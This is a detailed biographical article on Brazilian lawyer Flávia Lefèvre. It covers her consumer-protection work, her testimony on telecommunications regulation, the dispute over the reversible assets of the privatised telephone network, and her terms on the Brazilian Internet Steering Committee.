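# Flávia Lefèvre, Brazilian consumer and digital-rights lawyer

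## Legal training and work for consumer organisations

Flávia Lefèvre Guimarães is a São Paulo lawyer who has worked on consumer protection, telecommunications and internet policy in Brazil. She advised consumer associations and represented consumers inside the federal telecommunications regulator. Until 2020 she also held a seat for non-profit organisations on the Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil (CGI.br), the committee of government, business, academic and non-profit members that guides the country's internet governance. Brazil privatised its state telephone companies in 1998, and the large telephone operators went on to sell most of the country's broadband. Lefèvre carried much the same legal arguments from telephony to broadband, so her career shows in some detail how Brazilian consumer law came to apply to the internet.

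Most of what is on record about Lefèvre's education and early career comes from a CV dated 14 January 2011 on the CGI.br website. She took a bachelor's degree and a master's in law at the Pontifícia Universidade Católica de São Paulo (PUC-SP), and defended her master's dissertation on 24 November 1997. She worked there as an assistant teacher of methodology and legal logic from 1996 to 1999, and from 2000 to 2003 taught consumer law at the São Paulo bar's school for practising lawyers. She practised civil litigation and was a partner at Rubens Naves, Santos Junior & Hesketh from 1995 to 2003 and at Lescher Lefèvre from 2004.

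Lefèvre began working for consumer organisations in 1998 at the Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor (Idec), where she coordinated a project on consumers and public services until 2001, under an agreement with the Inter-American Development Bank. She also ran Idec's legal department in 1999 and 2000. In 2001 she became legal consultant to PROTESTE, another consumer association. She sat on its board until July 2005 and joined its advisory council in April 2009. Both organisations are funded by their members' contributions. Idec (2012) says it was founded in July 1987, and PROTESTE has reported more than 250,000 individual members.

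Lefèvre's CV lists more and more work on public utilities from about this time. She co-wrote a book on protecting the consumers of public services (2001) and contributed to another on regulation in Brazil and the United States (2004). She joined the board of Ilumina, an institute concerned with the energy sector, in 2003, and sat on the São Paulo bar's commission on economic regulation and competition from 2007.

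The CV is the only source for the teaching posts, the two law firms, the posts at Idec, the seats on PROTESTE's governing bodies, the list of books and the date of the dissertation. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's short profile, *Flávia Lefèvre*, confirms the master's from PUC-SP and gives its field as civil procedure. The regulator's annual reports confirm the advisory seat described below.

### Reaching the owners behind a company

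Lefèvre's dissertation dealt with the procedural side of the Brazilian legal doctrine of *desconsideração da personalidade jurídica*, and in 1998 she published a book on the doctrine under the Consumer Defence Code, Brazil's general consumer statute of 1990. A company is legally separate from its owners, who are not normally liable for its debts. Article 28 of the Code lets a judge set that separation aside when the company has harmed a consumer through abuse of a right, excess of power, an unlawful act or a breach of its articles of association, or when bad management has led to insolvency or closure. The article's fifth paragraph is broader, allowing the judge to hold the owners liable whenever the separation is in some way an obstacle to compensating the consumer.

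Suppose a consumer pays R$ 8,000 to a small firm for kitchen cabinets that never arrive, and a court orders the firm to return the money. The firm has no assets to seize, but its two owners have savings. Under the ordinary rule, the consumer recovers nothing because only the firm owes the debt. The fifth paragraph lets the consumer ask the judge to take the R$ 8,000 from the owners, without having to prove that they deliberately emptied the firm of its assets.

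The owners were not parties to the first case, which raises the procedural questions of whether the consumer must sue them from the start or the judge can bring them in after the firm fails to pay, and when they can defend themselves. Brazil had no statutory procedure for this in 1997 and introduced one only in the 2015 Code of Civil Procedure.

Lefèvre already knew this part of the Code. According to her CV, in 1992 she revised the second edition of a book on articles 18 to 38, which include article 28 and the rules on offers and advertising that she later used against the telephone companies.

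### Anatel and the consumer seat on its advisory council

The Agência Nacional de Telecomunicações (Anatel) regulates those companies. Congress created it before privatisation through the General Telecommunications Law (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 9.472, de 16 de julho de 1997*, 1997, with later amendments). Anatel is part of the federal administration and is linked to the Ministry of Communications but not subordinate to it. Its directors serve fixed terms. The agency grants the right to provide services, writes rules, and inspects and fines providers.

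The same law sorts telecommunications services into two regimes, and much of Lefèvre's later work concerns the difference between them. In the public regime, a company holds a concession, a renewable fixed-term contract of up to twenty years. Anatel controls the tariffs, and the company has special duties to provide access to anyone regardless of location or income (universal service) and to avoid unjustified interruptions (continuity). In the private regime, a company needs only an authorisation, which has no end date and which Anatel must grant to any applicant that meets the conditions. The company sets its own prices, and Anatel must treat freedom as the rule and restrictions as the exception. In 2012, fixed-line telephony was the only service under concession, while mobile telephony and broadband were provided under authorisations.

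Lefèvre held a consumer seat on Anatel's advisory council, the Conselho Consultivo, from February 2006 to February 2009. Anatel's *Relatório Anual* for 2006 gives 17 February as the start date, and the 2008 report still lists her as a member. The end date comes from her CV, but it fits the three-year term set by law. The council has twelve seats, two each for the Senate, the Chamber of Deputies, the executive, the operators, the users and society at large (Pieranti and Fernandes, *Conselhos de usuários de serviços de telecomunicações*, 2024). Members are unpaid and cannot serve a second term.

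The council gives an opinion on the general plan for granting concessions, universal-service targets and other government telecommunications policy before these go to the ministry. It advises on moving a service into or out of the public regime, reviews the annual reports of Anatel's board, and may ask the board for information and make proposals to it. It cannot make rules, set tariffs, grant licences or impose fines. Anatel makes those decisions, under a board of five whom the president nominates and the Senate approves. Users have only two of the council's twelve seats and its votes are not binding, so a consumer representative could hope for little more than information and a hearing.

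Anatel's president conceded in the 2006 report that the rapid growth of services had sometimes hurt their quality and had sharply increased complaints to consumer bodies. In 2008 Anatel revised the general plan for granting concessions, one of the documents the council must give its view on.

### The hearing of 15 May 2012

Three years after leaving the council, Lefèvre presented the consumers' case to the science, technology and communications committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. In her paper for the hearing, *Direito à Informação, Vinculação da Publicidade e Telemarketing em Telecomunicações*, Lefèvre Guimarães (2012) argued that every telecommunications service is a public service, because article 21 of the Constitution makes the federal government responsible for telecommunications whether it provides them itself or through concession, authorisation or permission.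 She said the operators were confusing the nature of a service with its regime to escape regulation and the transparency duties of public services. She added that leaving mobile telephony and broadband wholly in the private regime broke article 65 of the telecommunications law.

The argument can be challenged because article 175 of the Constitution, which Lefèvre also cited, refers to public services provided directly or under concession or permission, but does not mention authorisation. An operator's lawyer could argue that authorised services are therefore not public services. Congress also weakened the point about article 65 in 2019, when it adopted wording that allows even essential services to remain solely in the private regime if they carry no universal-service duty. But consumer rights do not depend on this argument, because the telecommunications law protects users in both regimes.

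The law on concessions defines an adequate service by such qualities as continuity, efficiency, courtesy and moderate tariffs. Lefèvre argued that a customer who cannot find out what a package contains or costs is not receiving an adequate service. In her view, the duty to inform lasts from the first offer to the end of the contract and also applies to Anatel, which had kept its proceedings against operators secret as a rule. A federal court in Rio Grande do Sul ordered Anatel to open the files, but the operators' association SindiTelebrasil got the ruling suspended. Anatel then repealed the secrecy rule under pressure from federal prosecutors and the public.

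Her most concrete complaint about missing information concerned the monthly charge for a fixed line. In February 2009 PROTESTE had asked Anatel to cut it from an average of R$ 28 to R$ 10 before tax, with unlimited local calls on the operator's own network. By May 2012 Anatel had not replied and, almost fourteen years after privatisation, still had no cost model, so nobody could tell whether R$ 28 was a fair price. In its 2006 report, Anatel had named the charge as one reason Brazilians were choosing prepaid mobiles over fixed lines. Lefèvre also cited PROTESTE's lawsuits over network assets, including the one it brought against Anatel in 2011, as cases where essential information had come out only with the help of prosecutors and judges.

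Articles 30 to 35 of the Code hold sellers to the terms of their offers and make them liable for any loss when they deliver less. Article 37 forbids misleading advertising, including by omission. Lefèvre used broadband speed as her test case. In October 2011 Anatel had issued quality rules that would require operators to deliver a minimum share of the advertised speed from November 2012. By her account, the minimum would start at 20 per cent and reach 60 per cent in 2014. Operators were talking of avoiding the rules by dropping any commitment on speed from their contracts. They also suggested that the rules did not cover the cheap "popular broadband" plans, which then had more than 1.2 million customers. PROTESTE wrote to Anatel about both points, and Lefèvre told the committee that Anatel had answered in the consumers' favour.

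She thought telemarketing made all of this worse. Consumers received dozens of calls and messages a month from different operators, which stressed the benefits of a plan but left out lock-in periods and when a promotional price would end.

Anatel's representative did not contest the legal premise about advertising. *Serviço Móvel Pessoal* (Baraviera, 2012) lists among the grounds for the new quality rules that all advertising and every offer bind the authorised company. The same slides cite article 22 for these companies' duty to provide adequate, efficient and continuous services. Lefèvre had counted article 22 among the Code's provisions on public services, so on this point Anatel was already applying to private-regime operators the kind of duty she said they were trying to avoid.

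In *O Setor de Telecomunicações*, Levy (2012) answered for the operators' group SindiTelebrasil, asking the deputies to judge complaints against a base of 324 million customers, 70 per cent more than the population of Brazil. Contacts with public consumer-protection offices had fallen from 845 to 788 per million customers between 2010 and 2011, and companies had hired 50,000 call-centre staff since a government decree on customer service. These improvements are real but modest. Levy also reported that most of the contacts came from customers with doubts about their bills, which is close to Lefèvre's own complaint.

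The two sides also disagreed about who should measure broadband quality. Under the rules, the operators had to choose and pay the measuring body, and they chose the consultancy PwC. Lefèvre relayed a criticism by Demi Getschko of CGI.br that the planned measuring points lay inside each operator's own network. Getschko compared this to judging an office switchboard only by calls between two of its extensions. Levy defended PwC as the best technical solution at the lowest cost and stressed that Anatel had taken part throughout, but this defence did not address the location of the measuring points.

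### The hearing of 8 August 2017

Five years later the Chamber's consumer defence committee held a hearing on mobile telephony. Lefèvre Guimarães (2017), in *Problemas de qualidade da Telefonia Móvel*, cited CGI.br's survey data for 2015, which showed that 65 per cent of internet users in the two lowest income classes went online only through mobile devices, against 8 per cent in the highest. Poor mobile service therefore harmed low-income users the most, since they usually had no other way to get online.

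She relied on Anatel's own customer survey for evidence of service quality. The average score was 6.7, and the companies' ability to solve problems scored no higher than 5.5. She also cited the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), the federal audit court, which had examined Anatel's work in 2016. In July 2012 Anatel had stopped three of the four largest operators from selling new SIM cards, then lifted the ban in return for improvement plans. The TCU found that Anatel never checked all the promised measures, that quality did not improve over the period, and that Anatel replaced penalties already due with new targets. It also found that many of Anatel's indicators were purely technical and did not measure user satisfaction. According to the TCU, operators paid only 2 per cent of the fines that Anatel imposed.

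Lefèvre concluded that the regulatory model no longer suited the importance of mobile telephony, and that companies still failed to inform customers clearly before and after the sale. She also held that prepaid data plans violated the net neutrality guarantee in the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users and providers. She thought enforcement was weak, partly because the large operators had too much influence over Anatel and partly because Anatel lacked money.

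Diniz (2017), in *Desafios para expandir o acesso à internet em banda larga no interior*, replied for Anatel that the record on complaints had improved. Complaints registered with the agency fell from 2.05 million in the first half of 2016 to 1.77 million in the first half of 2017, and the number of municipalities with critically bad service was also falling. Complaints to local consumer-protection offices dropped during 2016 but rose by 2.8 per cent in early 2017. The trend is some evidence against the claim that nothing had improved, but Diniz's slides do not address the TCU's finding about the unenforced penalties.

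There was little disagreement about money. Lefèvre had complained that less than 30 per cent of the inspection fees collected in the Fistel fund went back to Anatel. Diniz reports an even lower share, with about 6 per cent of the fees used, or R$ 5.2 billion of the R$ 85.9 billion collected from 1997 to 2016. Duprat (2017), arguing for the operators in *Serviços de Telecomunicações*, made a similar complaint about the sector's funds as a whole. Duprat also blamed poor coverage on spectrum auctions designed to raise revenue and on more than 300 state and municipal laws that obstruct the building of antennas.

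Duprat drew on the same 2015 survey as Lefèvre and also focused on poor households, which made up most of the 32.8 million without internet access. But Duprat proposed a different remedy, public funding for unprofitable areas, and opposed a bill to abolish data caps on fixed broadband, arguing that caps help bring poorer households online.

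## The dispute over the assets of the privatised telephone network, 2011 to the present

Lefèvre represented PROTESTE in its 2011 lawsuit against Anatel over the exchanges, cables, ducts, towers and buildings that the telephone companies had held since privatisation. Many of these are reversible assets, which must pass to the state or the next operator when a concession ends so that the service can continue. She later represented the organisations that went back to court in 2022 to enforce the judgment. The two sides disagree about which assets are reversible, who owns them and above all what they are worth. For one company, Oi, estimates range from R$ 5.8 billion to R$ 101 billion.

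### From privatisation to migration

In 1996 the state holding company Telebrás and its subsidiaries ran 95 per cent of Brazil's telephone network. Users had paid for much of its growth through bill surcharges and contracts to help finance new lines. The TCU described the transfer to private owners in a 2019 ruling on Anatel's control of the assets. In June 1998 Anatel signed concession contracts with the subsidiaries, free of charge and valid until the end of 2005. The national development bank then auctioned 51.79 per cent of the voting shares in three regional groups and the long-distance operator Embratel. The buyers acquired companies, and the networks stayed inside them. In December 2005 Anatel renewed the concessions for twenty years, this time for a fee.

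The concession contract must identify the reversible assets, and the operator needs Anatel's approval to sell, mortgage or replace them. Since January 2007, Anatel's rules have also required operators to put the proceeds of any sale into a separate bank account and spend them on the concession. When the concession ends, possession of the assets passes automatically to the federal government, which may owe compensation for investment costs the operator has not yet written off.

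Law 13.879/2019 allows an operator to exchange its concession for an authorisation, which carries fewer duties, and keep the assets for good. In return, it must invest a sum that Anatel calculates as the difference between the expected value of the service under an authorisation and under a concession. The company spends this money itself, with priority for high-capacity data networks in areas without adequate competition, so a low valuation of the assets means less investment in broadband. According to *O Estado de Exceção das Teles*, a technical note by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights organisations, a company that did not switch to an authorisation could bid for a new contract from 2026 or hand everything back.

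### PROTESTE's lawsuit and the question of ownership

In April 2011 the television network Bandeirantes reported that operators were selling buildings they had received at privatisation, or pledging them in debt cases. Anatel answered on 7 April that the assets had belonged to the Telebrás companies, never to the Union, and now belonged to the firms that had bought control of those companies.

The note appears in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Bens Reversíveis em Contratos de Concessão de Serviços de Telecomunicação* (2011), a paper prepared by the prosecution service at the audit court for a Chamber hearing on 31 May. The prosecutors took the opposite view, arguing that the public had paid for the assets through telephone tariffs, so an operator was entitled to its profit but could not keep the assets. They also suggested amending the telecommunications law so that ownership, and not only possession,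 would pass to the Union, which implies that the existing wording left the companies an argument.

However, Anatel accepted in the same note that assets used for fixed telephony must revert regardless of who owns them, and that an unauthorised sale does not cancel this obligation. The TCU later held that the buyers had known about the obligation when they bought the companies, and that the state had never given up its claim.

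The operators' argument at the hearing was about which assets revert. Levy (2011), in *Bens Reversíveis da Concessão do STFC*, argued that only assets indispensable to the service revert, and that this excludes some of what the companies acquired at privatisation. An exchange for 10,000 lines took up 400 square metres in 1975, 100 in 1998 and 15 in 2011. Levy asked whether fixed telephony would still exist in 2025, and why the Union should pay compensation for equipment that nobody needed. This argument is persuasive for equipment but less so for surplus buildings, which can be sold for other uses and whose sale proceeds the operators had to put back into the concession.

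PROTESTE sued Anatel and the Union that month. It asked the court to order inventories of the reversible assets under the 1998 and 2005 contracts, have the inventories attached to those contracts, and annul a proposed new regulation on the assets. On 11 June 2012 a federal judge granted the request for inventories and gave the defendants 180 days to comply. The judge relied partly on a 2010 internal audit, in which Anatel's auditors found that the agency had done nothing to monitor the assets between 1998 and 2001. Anatel and the Union appealed, but the appeal judges ruled unanimously against them, and the judgment became final.

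### What the audit court found

The TCU had reached similar conclusions before the lawsuit. In December 2008 Anatel's staff told the TCU's auditors that they did not have basic totals readily available. Later that month Anatel's lawyers assured the TCU that the agency had absolute control of the lists of assets. By 2010 the auditors had counted roughly one inspection per operator since privatisation, some of them unfinished, and concluded that Anatel's information came mostly from what the companies chose to report.

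In 2015 the TCU ordered Anatel to work out how much each operator had earned from selling reversible assets since 2007. Anatel appealed, arguing that the operators' lists for 2007 to 2014 held almost 34 million records and that checking them would take more than 36,000 hours, over a third of the hours it had spent on inspections in 2015. It also argued that the operators had reinvested what they earned from sales, because the total acquisition cost of the assets had risen from R$ 99.5 billion to R$ 121.6 billion over the same years.

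The court's technical staff accepted that the workload was a problem and proposed extending the deadline and shortening the period to be examined. They rejected the argument about reinvestment because a rising total does not show whether the assets are up to date or which of them would be available if a concession ended early. In its ruling, the TCU changed the order but blamed Anatel for twenty years of negligence. The court held that it was no longer feasible to trace every sale and replacement since 1998 and that the damage could at best be limited.

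### The bill and Lefèvre's case against it

The law that allowed migration began as a bill known in the Senate as PLC 79/2016. According to a 2023 TCU ruling on the migrations, the Senate received the bill on 30 November 2016 and sent it to the president six days later, after review by a single committee. Opponents went to the Supreme Court, and the bill returned to Congress. It was still there on 10 December 2018, when Lefèvre spoke against it at an industry event in Brasília.

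Lefèvre Guimarães (2018), in *Os impactos esperados do PLC 79/2016*, argued that the public regime was not to blame for poor investment, since broadband was already in the private regime and its infrastructure was still inadequate. In São Paulo, an average of 2,181 users shared each mobile antenna, against an international benchmark of 1,000. In the outlying district of Cidade Tiradentes, the figure was 16,900. The operators blamed the shortage of antennas on local laws, which they had complained about to the Chamber in 2017.

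Her constitutional objection rested on articles 21 and 175, as her argument to the deputies had in 2012, and the same reply about authorised services can be made to it. This time she was objecting to the bill's new wording for article 65, which would let a government move an essential service wholly into the private regime by first lifting its universal-service duties.

Lefèvre then discussed the risks that the TCU had identified in 2016 in any change of model. The first was damage to public funds through miscalculated balances and undue favour to interested parties. One disputed balance was R$ 3.5 billion from a 2008 swap of universal-service targets. The TCU had also found in 2008 that Anatel, ten years after privatisation, still lacked the data it needed for the economic regulation of a concession. The missing data, together with the poor control of the assets, gave a practical reason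 to doubt that Anatel could price them correctly, regardless of the constitutional argument.

Lefèvre's last objection was that the bill would let companies renew their rights to radio frequencies indefinitely. Under the existing rules, they could renew once, after which the frequency band returned to the state for a new auction. She quoted a note by Senate advisers, who warned of a kind of perpetual authorisation and pointed out that Anatel had raised about R$ 30 billion from spectrum auctions since 1997. That sum gives an idea of the scale but is not an estimate of the loss, because it does not account for anything the companies might pay for renewals.

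The bill became law on 3 October 2019. One of the clauses Lefèvre had singled out limits the reversible assets in the calculation to those "essential and effectively employed" in the service under concession. Assets that also carry other services count only in proportion to their use for that service. If a duct is worth R$ 100,000 and telephony accounts for a fifth of its use, only R$ 20,000 enters the calculation, though the company keeps the whole duct and can go on using it for broadband.

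### From Anatel's calculation to the Oi and Vivo settlements

In 2022 Anatel put the value of migration for all the concession holders at R$ 22.6 billion, and raised this to R$ 33.6 billion after the TCU reviewed its work. The companies thought the Union owed them money. They said the growth of mobile telephony had made their concessions unprofitable and that Anatel had changed the contracts unilaterally. According to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Oi and Telefônica (which trades as Vivo) were claiming more than R$ 36 billion in arbitration.

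Anatel and Oi then negotiated under a conciliation procedure at the TCU, and Anatel kept the terms confidential. The coalition's members, whose 2020 lawsuit against Anatel's valuation method was still pending, asked the judge in that case to suspend the talks. In a July 2024 letter, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) complained that the TCU had approved the Oi agreement over the objections of its own auditors and of the prosecutors. The coalition wrote to the attorney general's office twice more in August, first asking it to intervene before the migrations went through (*Solicitação de Intervenção Preventiva no Processo de Migração de Concessão Pública*, 2024) and then requesting a meeting (*Solicitação de Reunião para Discussão sobre Bens Reversíveis no Processo de Migração*, 2024). Anatel approved Oi's migration in November and Vivo's in December.

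### Why the valuations differ so much

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| R$ 105 billion | Total value of all operators' reversible assets, 2013 |
| R$ 17.7 billion | Part of their cost not yet amortised, 2013 |
| R$ 74 billion | Net present value of the access and transport networks alone, 2013 |
| R$ 121.6 billion | Acquisition cost of all operators' reversible assets, 2014 |
| R$ 33.6 billion | Anatel's revised value of migration for all operators |
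| R$ 5.8 billion | Oi's reversible assets, as accepted by Anatel |
| R$ 101 billion | Oi's reversible assets, as estimated by the coalition |
| R$ 4.5 billion | Vivo's reversible assets, as accepted by Anatel |

Lefèvre's slides gave the three figures for 2013. The R$ 105 billion is in line with the acquisition costs that the TCU reported for other years, which are the total the companies paid for everything on their lists, before depreciation. After depreciation, R$ 17.7 billion, or 17 per cent, remained on the books. The R$ 74 billion came from a study by Anatel and measures future earnings, discounted to the present. Equipment can keep earning money long after it is fully depreciated, so the networks alone could be worth more than four times the book value of all the assets. The TCU warned that inconsistencies in the lists made the depreciated values unreliable.

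The R$ 121.6 billion is the acquisition cost of the assets in 2014, before depreciation, not their market price. It appears as the acquisition cost in one part of the TCU's ruling, but the judge who wrote the ruling also called it a current estimate in another. Brasil de Fato, a news site, wrongly reported it as the assets' value in 2019.

The measures can differ widely. For example, a company may have bought a building and a telephone switch for R$ 1 million each and written both off. If the building would now sell for R$ 3 million and the switch is scrap, the pair has an acquisition cost of R$ 2 million, a book value of zero and a market value of R$ 3 million.

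Anatel's method gave no value to assets that the companies had fully depreciated, which were 49.18 per cent of the total. The TCU's auditors accepted that some of these might really be worthless, but said that someone had to value them first and nobody had. They found Fiat Uno cars from 2011 on the books at zero when the standard price guide put them at R$ 25,000. This seems to be the coalition's best argument. If a concession ran its course, the Union would receive a fully depreciated building without owing compensation for it, because compensation depends on book value rather than on what the building is worth.

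Lefèvre was less precise when she told Brasil de Fato that 49.8 per cent of Oi's assets had been counted as worthless even though they were real estate, which only gains value. The auditors' percentage covered all the operators, not just Oi, and the lists include a lot of equipment as well as buildings. The cars belonged to Sercomtel, a small operator.

The coalition's figure of R$ 101 billion for Oi is more than seventeen times the amount that Anatel accepted. It is also 83 per cent of the 2014 acquisition cost for the whole country, R$ 121.6 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could reach it without valuing old equipment at close to its purchase price. The coalition's claim of a total loss of R$ 163 billion is even harder to support, because it exceeds the national acquisition cost. Inflation since 2014 might explain the difference, but Brasil de Fato reports no calculation.

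There is a smaller gap that does not depend on acquisition cost. The amounts for Oi and Vivo total R$ 10.3 billion, less than a third of the R$ 33.6 billion that Anatel had calculated for all the operators, although the coalition says Oi's concession alone covered 95 per cent of the country. Some of the reduction may be due to the settlement of the companies' own claims.

Anatel answers that the calculation counts only assets essential to the service and actually used for it, and that the value returns to the public as investment. The law supports it on both points, and so does a 2009 TCU ruling on the conversion of mobile concessions into authorisations. The court held that reversibility existed to keep a service running, not to repay the state for assets bought with public money, and saw no loss because the service had continued. On this reading, unused copper and empty exchange floors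 add little or nothing to the valuation, and acquisition cost is the wrong measure. But Anatel's answer does not address the auditors' complaint about the unvalued assets, and a company has to invest only as much as the valuation requires.

### Enforcing the 2012 judgment

PROTESTE never enforced its judgment, and the court archived the file. In 2022 Intervozes, Idec and two other non-profits, IBEB and Nupef, asked the 13th federal civil court in the Federal District to enforce the judgment. Lefèvre represented all of them except Idec, which had its own lawyer.

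Anatel objected that it had no duty to attach full inventories to the 1998 contracts and had already supplied those for 2005. The Union added that the organisations had no standing because they had not been parties to the original case. In their reply of 31 March 2023, which Lefèvre signed, Intervozes, Idec, IBEB e Nupef (2023) pointed out that the courts had already rejected the argument about 1998, and that Anatel could not raise it again against a final judgment. On standing, they relied on the Consumer Defence Code. They argued that the network serves an indeterminate public and the interest in it cannot be divided into individual claims, so any qualified association may defend that interest. If the association that won a case does not enforce the judgment within sixty days, others may do so. They conceded to Anatel that no assets had reverted to the Union at privatisation, because the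 Telebrás subsidiaries had kept them.

In February 2025 Judge Edna Márcia Silva Medeiros Ramos ruled partly in their favour and gave Anatel thirty days to publish the inventories drawn up since 2005. The order therefore did not cover the 1998 starting inventory, which the TCU had called essential for reclaiming the assets. Marcelo Saldanha, the president of IBEB, told Brasil de Fato that the organisations wanted an independent valuation and would press for new terms if it showed errors.

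Anatel said that it would not appeal, that it had always been transparent, and that it had withheld some data on the TCU's guidance. Its claim of transparency has some support. Moura Filho (2015) told a Chamber hearing that Anatel had published the lists of reversible assets since 2012. From 2014 anyone could search them online by description, acquisition cost, residual value and, for buildings, address. But these lists cover only reversible assets. An inventory covers everything the company owns and states which items are reversible and what condition they are in, so an outsider needs it to see what a company has left off the list. In July 2016 Anatel itself refused to approve the operators' lists for 2005 to 2014, with one exception.

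### After the ruling

The migrations have gone ahead. In 2026 Anatel approved the terms for Sercomtel, which must invest R$ 52.75 million, partly in 4G coverage for remote areas, according to Telecompaper's *Anatel approves transition of Sercomtel's fixed-line concession*. TeleSíntese reported that the federal appeals court had removed a case on reversible assets from its docket after Anatel cited new facts about the migrations. It is not clear whether this was the 2020 lawsuit or another one.

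Oi's finances have since collapsed. Bucco (2026), in *Anatel considera suficientes R$ 150 milhões oferecidos por bancos para garantir serviços*, reports that in July 2026 Anatel judged that R$ 150 million offered by banks would cover the company's essential services until 2028. A court declared Oi bankrupt in August. By then the company had agreed to sell its fixed-line unit to Método Telecomunicações for R$ 60.1 million, and the competition authority has given final approval, according to Telecompaper's *Oi gets Cade confirmation for fixed telephony sale to Metodo*. DOL's *Anatel aprova venda da telefonia fixa da Oi após falência da operadora* (2026) reports the same price and says Anatel approved the sale unanimously. Bonatelli (2026), in *Anatel autoriza venda da telefonia fixa da Oi*, notes that the agency required guarantees and the continuation of essential services.

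The price is about 1 per cent of the R$ 5.8 billion that Anatel had accepted for Oi's reversible assets. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Método bought only one business unit and took on the duty to keep essential services running. The sale has not ended the argument over the settlement. TeleSíntese reported that a congressional committee approved a request in 2026 by the deputy Evair de Melo to the federal comptroller's office about the Oi agreement and the reversible assets.

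## The third-sector seat on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, to 2020

Lefèvre served two terms on CGI.br, from 31 May 2014 to mid-2020, in one of its four seats for the third sector, the Brazilian term for non-profit and non-governmental organisations. CGI.br had money to spend and oversaw a national registry, unlike Anatel's advisory council, where she had sat earlier.

### What CGI.br can decide

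The committee's main powers come from a 2003 presidential decree. CGI.br's *Relatório com manifestações na audiência pública realizada em 17/11/2017* (2017), the record of a public hearing, lists five. CGI.br sets strategic guidelines for the use and development of the internet in Brazil, and sets guidelines for registering names under .br and allocating internet addresses. It also promotes studies of security standards, recommends technical procedures, and promotes research, including the surveys of internet use that Lefèvre and the operators both quoted to the deputies in 2017. The Marco Civil also gives the committee a right to be heard when the government regulates exceptions to net neutrality.

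Most of this binds nobody outside the committee. In April 2014 the members discussed a resolution recommending IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Renato Martini, from the president's office, complained that "recommend" made an urgent matter sound optional, but accepted that CGI.br had no mandate to order anything (CGI.br, *Ata da Reunião de 04 de Abril 2014*, 2014).

The committee has more control over NIC.br, the non-profit that runs the .br registry on its behalf, than over network operators. Registration fees fund NIC.br, and the surplus goes to research, security work, events and travel. When the committee resolves to fund a project, NIC.br draws up the contract and pays. But its resolutions on how operators should run their networks have no effect unless a regulator or the operators adopt them.

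### Seats and elections

CGI.br has 21 members. Nine represent government bodies, including several ministries, Anatel and the national research council. Business has four seats, the third sector four and the academic community three. The last seat is for a recognised internet expert, and Demi Getschko held it throughout Lefèvre's time on the committee. The science ministry supplies the coordinator, who chairs the meetings and sets the agenda. Councillors are unpaid.

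Organisations elect the business, third-sector and academic members for three years, under rules set out in CGI.br's *Chamada para convocação do Processo de Eleição em 2020*. A non-profit that wants to vote registers online and sends documents showing that it has existed for at least two years, works at state or national level and has dealt with internet matters. An electoral commission checks the documents. Each approved organisation may nominate one candidate and vote for one. The four third-sector candidates with the most votes take the seats, and the next four become alternates. The commission publishes the names of the organisations that voted for each candidate.

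A candidate with more than a fifth of the votes is guaranteed a seat under this system. If 100 organisations vote and one candidate gets 21 votes, four rivals would need at least 21 each to threaten the seat, a total of 84, but only 79 votes remain. A well-organised regional group can therefore win a seat without much support elsewhere.

Thiago Tavares, another third-sector councillor, thought this had gone too far. According to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de Agosto de 2019* (2019), he said that in one election almost 80 per cent of the third-sector organisations came from Paraíba, a small north-eastern state, and that organisations were plainly coordinating their votes at the expense of national bodies. Percival Henriques, also from the third sector, attributed Paraíba's numbers to more than six years of local mobilisation and said that the rules allowed organisations to vote together.

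The number of approved organisations across all sectors rose from 115 in 2004 to 620 in 2016. Even so, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2016) wrote a manual for that year's election because few people knew that civil-society organisations could take part. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026) published another guide with the same steps: registering, sending documents and voting.

### Two terms, 2014 to 2020

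Lefèvre first won the seat in the election that ended in early 2014. The third-sector result became final that April. She is not on the attendance list in CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 30 de maio de 2014* (2014), the minutes of the old term's last meeting. The new term began on 31 May, according to a CGI.br resolution (2014) that also made her joint coordinator of the advisory chamber on universal access and digital inclusion, replacing Veridiana Alimonti, who had not won re-election. CGI.br adopted the resolution on 22 August, at a meeting where its minutes (2014) list Lefèvre as present.

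The next election was under way in January 2017, with results expected by May. Lefèvre must have won a second term, because she was still a third-sector representative in December 2017, August 2019 and April 2020. That term ended in mid-2020. New councillors introduced themselves on 28 August, and CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 28 de Agosto de 2020* (2020) lists the four third-sector members as Beatriz Barbosa, Laura Tresca, Domingos Sávio and Henriques, the only one of the four re-elected.

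The CV dated January 2011 may come from an earlier, unsuccessful candidacy. CGI.br held an election round in 2010. In the 2016 round, the list of candidates came out around January 2017, and candidates in 2020 had to send a CV for publication on the committee's website. If the 2010 round followed the same calendar and rules, the CV's date fits a candidacy, but no list of candidates confirms that she ran.

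### The Internet Forum and the 2017 budget

In January 2017 the coordinator, Maximiliano Martinhão, proposed cuts to spending on events and travel. According to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 27 janeiro de 2017* (2017), his reason was that a draft budget had set aside R$ 17 million for events, sponsorship and travel, against R$ 7 million for cybersecurity. He wanted to suspend the Fórum da Internet no Brasil, the committee's annual public conference, and the travel grants for people who attended its advisory chambers.

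Lefèvre objected first that she had seen the proposal only when Martinhão presented it, although the rules required documents in advance. She argued that the committee should judge the forum and the chambers by their social benefit as well as their cost. She said that people without money, or outside São Paulo, would drop out if the grants stopped, and that the sectors that could pay their own way would gain influence. She also thought that suspending the forum in the political climate of the time would close a democratic channel.

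Martinhão answered that people with a genuine interest did not need support to take part, and that the forum had become mainly a space for civil society. Eduardo Levy, who had spoken for the operators in the Chamber, said that the telecommunications companies had stopped attending because of the forum's design. Eduardo Parajo, for the internet providers, saw no point in paying people from other regions to travel to a forum whose location was chosen to hear local opinion.

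Lefèvre's case was stronger on money than on elections. Anatel's representative saw no serious budget shortage, and a NIC.br director confirmed that it had substantial reserves. Lefèvre also credited the forum with an "indisputable" role in the growth of the electorate, but the largest increase, from 142 organisations to 403, came between 2007 and 2010, before the first forum in 2011.

The committee halted preparations until a working group, which included Lefèvre and Levy, could propose a new format. The forum went ahead in Rio de Janeiro that November. By 2019 it was choosing its workshops from public proposals. Of the 27 selected, 16 came from the third sector and only two from business, so Martinhão's complaint about balance still applied.

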